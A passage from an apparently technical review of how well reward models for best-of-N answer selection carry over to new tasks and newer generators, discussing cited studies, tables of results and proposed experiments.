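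Finally, selection may fail on a new task because the candidates are poor, even when the reward model is good. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models entirely on mathematical web pages. The models learned to score a passage's real continuation above continuations taken from other passages. A 7-billion-parameter version improved selection in maths and on two unrelated tests, about hate speech and following instructions. The gains often kept growing as candidates were added, up to 32, especially with larger generators. A 3-billion-parameter version gave little or no benefit with a 1-billion-parameter generator, but clear gains with larger ones. The study compares its models with random selection and other reward models, so it doesn't show whether they would beat voting.

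Poor candidates can't explain the results on personalised writing, since a fine-tuned reward model found much better texts among the same 64 candidates. They can't explain the results in law either, because VersaPRM gained there with the same generator. The cause is less certain in history, where VersaPRM gained only 1.5 points after training on 81 history questions. Either there was little to gain from choosing among the candidates, or 81 questions were too few.

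One experiment could tell these explanations apart. It would use a single maths-trained reward model and fixed sets of candidates in maths and law, with questions chosen so that the share of correct candidates has the same distribution in both subjects. This makes the headroom similar. The researchers would then change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
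|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Give the reward model a passage stating the relevant law, but not the answer | Its gain over voting in law rises |
| Surface cues | Rewrite every candidate in the style of the maths training data, with the same content | Its gain over voting in law rises |
| Different mistakes | Insert known errors of several types into correct solutions in both subjects | It finds each type equally often in both, but the types it misses are commoner in law |
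| Little to gain | Train a second reward model on law and use it on the same candidates | It doesn't beat voting either |

The passage of law needs a control, such as an equally long passage on an unrelated legal topic, in case extra text alone changes the scores. More than one explanation could be right, and combining the changes would show how much of the gap each accounts for.

The experiment would need far more than 150 questions per subject. With independent questions in each subject, the variance of the difference between two gains is the sum of their variances. If using the reward model instead of voting changes the outcome on 8% of questions, detecting a four-point difference between its gains in maths and law with 80% power would take about 800 questions in each subject.

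## Whether a reward model carries over to new generators and longer reasoning

*Generator shift* occurs when a reward model scores candidates from a different model, or in a different style of reasoning, than those in its training data. It happens whenever an engineer upgrades the generator and keeps the old reward model, even if the questions stay the same. It can be easy to mistake for task shift, because a new benchmark run often changes both the generator and the questions. The table gives invented gains over majority voting, in percentage points, for a reward model trained on an older generator's maths solutions.

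| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Law | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Changing only the subject causes a drop of one point, while changing only the generator causes a drop of four. A paper that compared the older generator on maths with the newer one on law would report a drop from 5.0 to 0.5 and might wrongly attribute it to the subject. Even with the same generator, a new task can change the style of reasoning, because generators tend to write longer solutions to harder questions.

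A stronger generator usually leaves less to gain, so the share of headroom recovered is a fairer measure across generators than the raw gain. In the 14-subject comparison by Lee and colleagues, the reward models were trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and then scored solutions from five generators to the same questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the discriminative PRM recovered 41% of the headroom and the generative ORM recovered 55%. With three other small models, the ranges were 40% to 46% for the PRM and 48% to 59% for the ORM. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 28% and 42%. Switching to another small model did not consistently reduce recovery, but both reward models did worse with the large one. The cause could be that the large model's solutions differ from the training solutions, or that the questions it sometimes gets wrong are harder to judge.

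In an earlier test with a stronger, unfamiliar generator, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*) trained PRMs on rollout labels from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and used them to select answers from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solves 66.2% of MATH500 with one answer. The best PRM reached 70.4% with 8 candidates and the same with 64. They suggest that a similar result with other models arose because the reward model had learned the limits of the weak model behind its labels, and so gave a low score to any step from which that model could not finish, even if a stronger generator could. However, gains beyond four candidates on MATH500 were also small when DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct itself was the generator, so the change of generator can't be the whole explanation.

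### Guiding reasoning models step by step

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, show how much a reasoning model's solutions differ from a standard maths model's. Asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the maths model Mathstral-7B pairs up the terms and reaches −50 in a few lines. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B also finds −50 early, but then tests the method on shorter series, considers alternatives and confirms the answer several times, which takes more than 800 tokens. The PRMs in the 2024 study were trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens.

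Dontsov and colleagues tested four standard maths models and three reasoning models with one process reward model (PRM), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. At each step, the generator wrote five continuations, each ending at the next blank line. The one the PRM scored highest became part of the solution. This is best-of-5 applied to every step, so ordinary selection among finished solutions might give different results. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for a single unguided answer and then with the PRM. Minerva is a set of university-level science and maths questions.

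| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard maths models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
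| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

The PRM improved all twelve results for the standard models, by 6.9 points on average. It lowered eight of the nine results for the reasoning models, by about two points on average. The ninth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, rose by 17.5 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that the PRM consistently failed to help reasoning models. It is also the only one of the 21 guided results that exceeds the oracle accuracy of four unguided answers (32% here). Step-by-step guidance can in principle exceed that accuracy, but the table may also contain a mistake.

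Part of the contrast comes from headroom. Four answers from Qwen3-8B included a correct one on 75% of MATH500 problems, one point more than a single answer achieved. For Mathstral, the figures were 58% with four answers and 40% with one. A lack of headroom can explain why the PRM didn't help, but not why accuracy fell.

The falls are small. By Wang's rule, the standard error on MATH500 is about two points, so only the largest of the three falls there, 4.6 points, is near the usual threshold for significance. Eight falls out of nine would be unusual if rises and falls were equally likely (p = 0.04), but the three models answered the same questions, so the nine results are not independent. The evidence that this PRM stopped helping reasoning models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed them.

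The unguided scores are also suspiciously low. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), the smaller Qwen3-4B in thinking mode solved 72% of the 2024 AIME problems, which are much harder than most of MATH500. Qwen3-8B should therefore have scored well above 74% on MATH500. A tight limit on output length could explain the low score. It would also penalise any guidance that made the reasoning longer, even if the PRM judged each step well.

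### Evidence from inside the PRM

Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the PRM relies on surface style when it scores reasoning models' output. They note that DeepSeekMath, which was trained with reinforcement learning but had no long thinking phase, still benefited from guidance. Thinking may therefore matter more than reinforcement learning, although the evidence comes from a single model.

To look for the cause, they took 12,000 reasoning steps from each generator and recorded the PRM's internal activations at every layer. They then fitted linear probes to predict the PRM's final score from each layer's activations, and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the probe predicts on unseen steps. On steps from standard maths models, $R^2$ was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the second half of the network. On steps from reasoning models, it was already above 0.6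 at the second of 28 layers. Early layers mostly carry simple information about the text, so the PRM's scores for reasoning models seem to depend on shallow cues. These cues could still be valid, because the probes do not test whether the scores were right.

They also trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features that are easier to interpret. Among the 32,768 features at layer 15, they looked for ones that were much more active on reasoning models' output. For each feature, with average activation $\bar a$ per token, they calculated

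$$\frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}}}{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}}+\bar a_{\text{standard}}}$$

and kept features that scored above 0.7 consistently across 72 pairs of text samples and again on 36 held-out pairs. Fifty features passed. Ten responded to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder", and 40 responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar details.

The paper overstates its case when it treats this 80% as direct evidence that the PRM scores style instead of mathematics. It selected features that distinguish two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between them. A feature can also be active without affecting the score. A stronger test would switch off the 40 formatting features and check whether the scores change and whether best-of-N selection improves.

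Reasoning models often try an approach, reject it and start again. Lee and colleagues found that PRMs handle such recoveries badly and make larger errors on longer solutions. These weaknesses could explain poor guidance more simply, even if formatting had no effect on the PRM's scores.

### What reward models read besides correctness

Changing the input tests more directly what a score depends on. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or altered parts of the question and solution, rescored the candidates and measured how selection changed. They used Skywork PRMs with candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a Llama-based ORM and PRM with candidates from the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives accuracy at N = 8, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

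| Input to the reward model | Qwen, 1.5B PRM | Qwen, 7B PRM | Llama, ORM | Llama, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.2% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.0% | 65.8% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5% | 66.2% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 65.2% | 64.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
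| *No selection* | *64.4%* | *64.4%* | *24.8%* | *24.8%* |

When the question was removed from their input, the Llama reward models still kept more than 70% of their gain over a single answer. Removing the question also changed a Skywork PRM's ranking of 4 to 32 candidates less than removing steps or substituting another question did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent and complete, and little on whether it answers the question.

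The results support only part of that conclusion. The loss from removing the question is not always minor, since the Llama ORM fell from 74.7% to 68.6% on GSM8K, about five standard errors by Wang's rule. When the question came from another problem, both Llama reward models selected slightly worse than chance, so they clearly use the question when they have one. Changing the numbers in a question also changed the scores a great deal, especially on GSM8K. A worked solution usually repeats the important facts from the question, so a reader could often check it without seeing the question. The Qwen results provide little evidence either way, because selection gained only about two points to begin with.

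A reward model that relies mostly on coherence could become less accurate when the generator changes. A weak generator's mistakes often make a solution incoherent. A stronger generator is more likely to misread a condition and then reason correctly from that misreading, so its wrong solution is still coherent. In long exploratory reasoning, a correct solution can look incoherent because it contains several abandoned attempts. Xu and colleagues did not test the same reward model on different generators, so this is a prediction.

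### Scores from a model's own probabilities

The way a reward model computes its score also affects how well it copes with new wording. Most discriminative reward models are *explicit*. They add a small output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer and uses the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

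Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before training, $\pi$ is the same model after training, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable. Earlier studies found that implicit reward models carry over less well, although both kinds can use the same base model, data and loss.

One suggested reason was that an implicit model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where checking a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but could not generate a single valid route.

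Their own explanation comes from what one training step does to other responses. Suppose training raises the score of a preferred response $y^+$ and lowers that of a rejected one $y^-$. If the internal representations $h$ stay fixed, an explicit model's score for another response $\bar y$ to a question $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\;h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big\rangle$$

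The score of $\bar y$ changes more when its representation is similar to that of the preferred response. A paraphrase usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. If a paraphrase uses different words, raising the original's score can lower the paraphrase's.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree, using four hand-written responses of each type. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

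Larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three training runs for each. The table shows average pairwise accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
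| Maths | Maths in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better when the wording changed, but implicit models trained on chat did better when the subject changed. Replacing the generator while keeping the questions is more like a change of wording, so the reward model that performs best with a new generator may not perform best on a new task. Even explicit models lost almost nine points on chat when the wording changed. The 98.8% should be read with caution because it comes from RewardBench's maths pairs, which a reward model can separate by style alone. None of these experiments measured best-of-N accuracy.

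### Retraining on the current generator

The obvious remedy for generator shift is to train the reward model on candidates from the generator it will judge. Aggarwal and colleagues trained language models as judges and used them to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Judges trained on the current generator's answers produced better results than judges trained on other models' answers or the larger GPT-OSS-120B prompted to judge. The experiments measured the generator after training, so they support the remedy but don't show how much it improves selection.

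There is less evidence from selection itself. In Ma, Zhang and Zhao's study of personalised writing, a tiny scorer trained on the generator's own candidates beat four general reward models on every dataset. But the scorer had also trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, so its advantage could come from familiarity with the generator, the task, or both.

Retraining the reward model for each generator upgrade requires new candidates and new labels. Outcome labels are easy to produce with an answer key. Step labels are harder, because human annotators have to read much longer reasoning, and rollout labels need many completions from the new model.

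A reward model also has to be tested on the new generator's candidates, since a better score on a fixed test may not carry over. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that answer directly with judges that reason first. The training method that gave higher accuracy on fixed data generally did not give better rewards once reinforcement learning began to change the generator. In one comparison, an early version of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, gave better rewards than a later, more accurate version. The paper does not identify the cause, and the result may not apply to generator upgrades, which change a generator differently than reinforcement learning does.

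### Reasoning before the verdict

A reward model that reasons before judging might depend less on style, because it can work through the content of an unfamiliar solution. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested this idea on translations of ordinary statements into formal logic. It measured the chance that a correct translation outscores a faulty one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The last column averages this chance over six formal styles absent from training.

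| Reward model | Familiar style | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 0.762 | 0.541 |
| PRM | 0.756 | 0.687 |
| Generative verifier, basic | 0.956 | 0.745 |
| Generative verifier, full method | 0.961 | 0.853 |

The full method clearly did best. However, the PRM scored slightly higher on three of the six unfamiliar styles than on the familiar one. The basic generative verifier lost more accuracy than the PRM and ended only 0.06 ahead of it. Training therefore contributed at least as much to the advantage as the generative format. The faulty translations were also made by deliberately altering correct ones, and these errors may be easier to detect than a new generator's natural mistakes.

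*AgentV-RL* (2026) measured best-of-N accuracy directly, using a verifier built on Qwen3-4B. On MATH500, the verifier reached 73.8% with 32 candidates and 79.0% with 128, while Qwen3-4B without the extra training reached 70.0% and 72.4%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the trained verifier reached 53.3% with 128 candidates. But Qwen3-4B can solve about 72% of those problems with a single answer, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. The verifier was therefore scoring candidates from a generator weaker than itself, which is the reverse of the situation after a generator upgrade.

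### Selection by the generator itself

If the generator also judges the candidates, the judge improves whenever the generator is upgraded. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that self-judging works poorly when a model rates its solutions one at a time, because the ratings have no common scale and models tend to approve their own wrong answers. If the model instead compares two of its solutions side by side, as GenSelect does with a whole group, some of that bias should cancel, because the model favours both.

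Their method asks the model to rate two solutions from 1 to 10 in the same prompt. Each comparison's weight is the gap between the two ratings divided by 9, the largest possible gap, except that near-ties get a small minimum weight. Each solution's score is its weighted share of wins. If a solution beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 5 to 6, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its score is 0.86 instead of the 0.50 that an ordinary win rate would give.

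Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 comparisons. The method first compares each candidate with a few others, then uses the remaining comparisons on candidates with similar scores, like a Swiss-system chess tournament. At the middle of the three budgets Singh and colleagues tested, the method makes 32 comparisons for 16 candidates.

The tests covered GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, two Qwen3-4B models and, for software repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing solutions side by side improved accuracy by up to 10% over rating them separately. Singh and colleagues also trained one model to generate and compare solutions at the same time, so that its judging kept up with its changing answers. With selection, this method gained 7% to 9% over both ordinary reinforcement learning and joint training with separate ratings.

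These results are among the most relevant for current reasoning models, but they mainly compare against the same model's separate ratings, so they leave open whether a trained reward model would do better. A generator that judges its own solutions may also miss the mistakes it tends to make. Ma and Zhang's voting study suggests that this matters, since eight more solutions from the same model hardly ever corrected a wrong vote, while programs that checked the answer sometimes did.

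### The distance to current generators

Most generators in the published selection studies are open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. As recently as September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested selection only on MATH500, with six generators from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Measurements by Aggarwal and colleagues give an idea of the gap. Their own test, PrincipiaBench, requires answers such as equations and matrices.

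| Generator | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | PrincipiaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.2% | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.8% | 35.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 64.9% | 53.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.2% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| o3 | 81.0% | 82.3% | 62.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most common generators in this literature, does no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters but does far better after long reasoning, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Even o3, the strongest model in the table, dates from early 2025. The strongest models in use in late 2026 are several generations newer, and they often work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person hours. Results from 8-billion-parameter models on school maths can suggest what might go wrong with these newer models, but can't show how large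 the effect would be.

A test on current models would first need harder questions. If a generator already solves 97% of a benchmark, a selector can add at most three percentage points, and detecting a one-point gain would take about 2,300 questions by Miller's formula and Wang's rule. The generator should be able to solve each question some of the time, and a program or an expert should be able to check the answers.

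To isolate generator shift, the researchers would give the same questions to an older and a newer generator, then compare results on questions that both solve about equally often. They would score each set of candidates with a reward model trained on the older generator and with a copy retrained on the newer one. To see whether either reward model is worth using, they would compare both with majority voting and the newer generator's own side-by-side judgements. They could also have a language model rewrite the newer candidates in the older style without changing their steps or answers. If the old reward model then selected well, style was the obstacle, but if it still failed, the new generator's mistakes were probably harder to recognise.

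The test would also have to specify which text the reward model scores. Companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outside researchers may not have the actual steps to give a PRM. Scoring the full reasoning, the summary and the final written solution separately would show how much this choice matters, but only the companies, or researchers using open models, could run all three versions.
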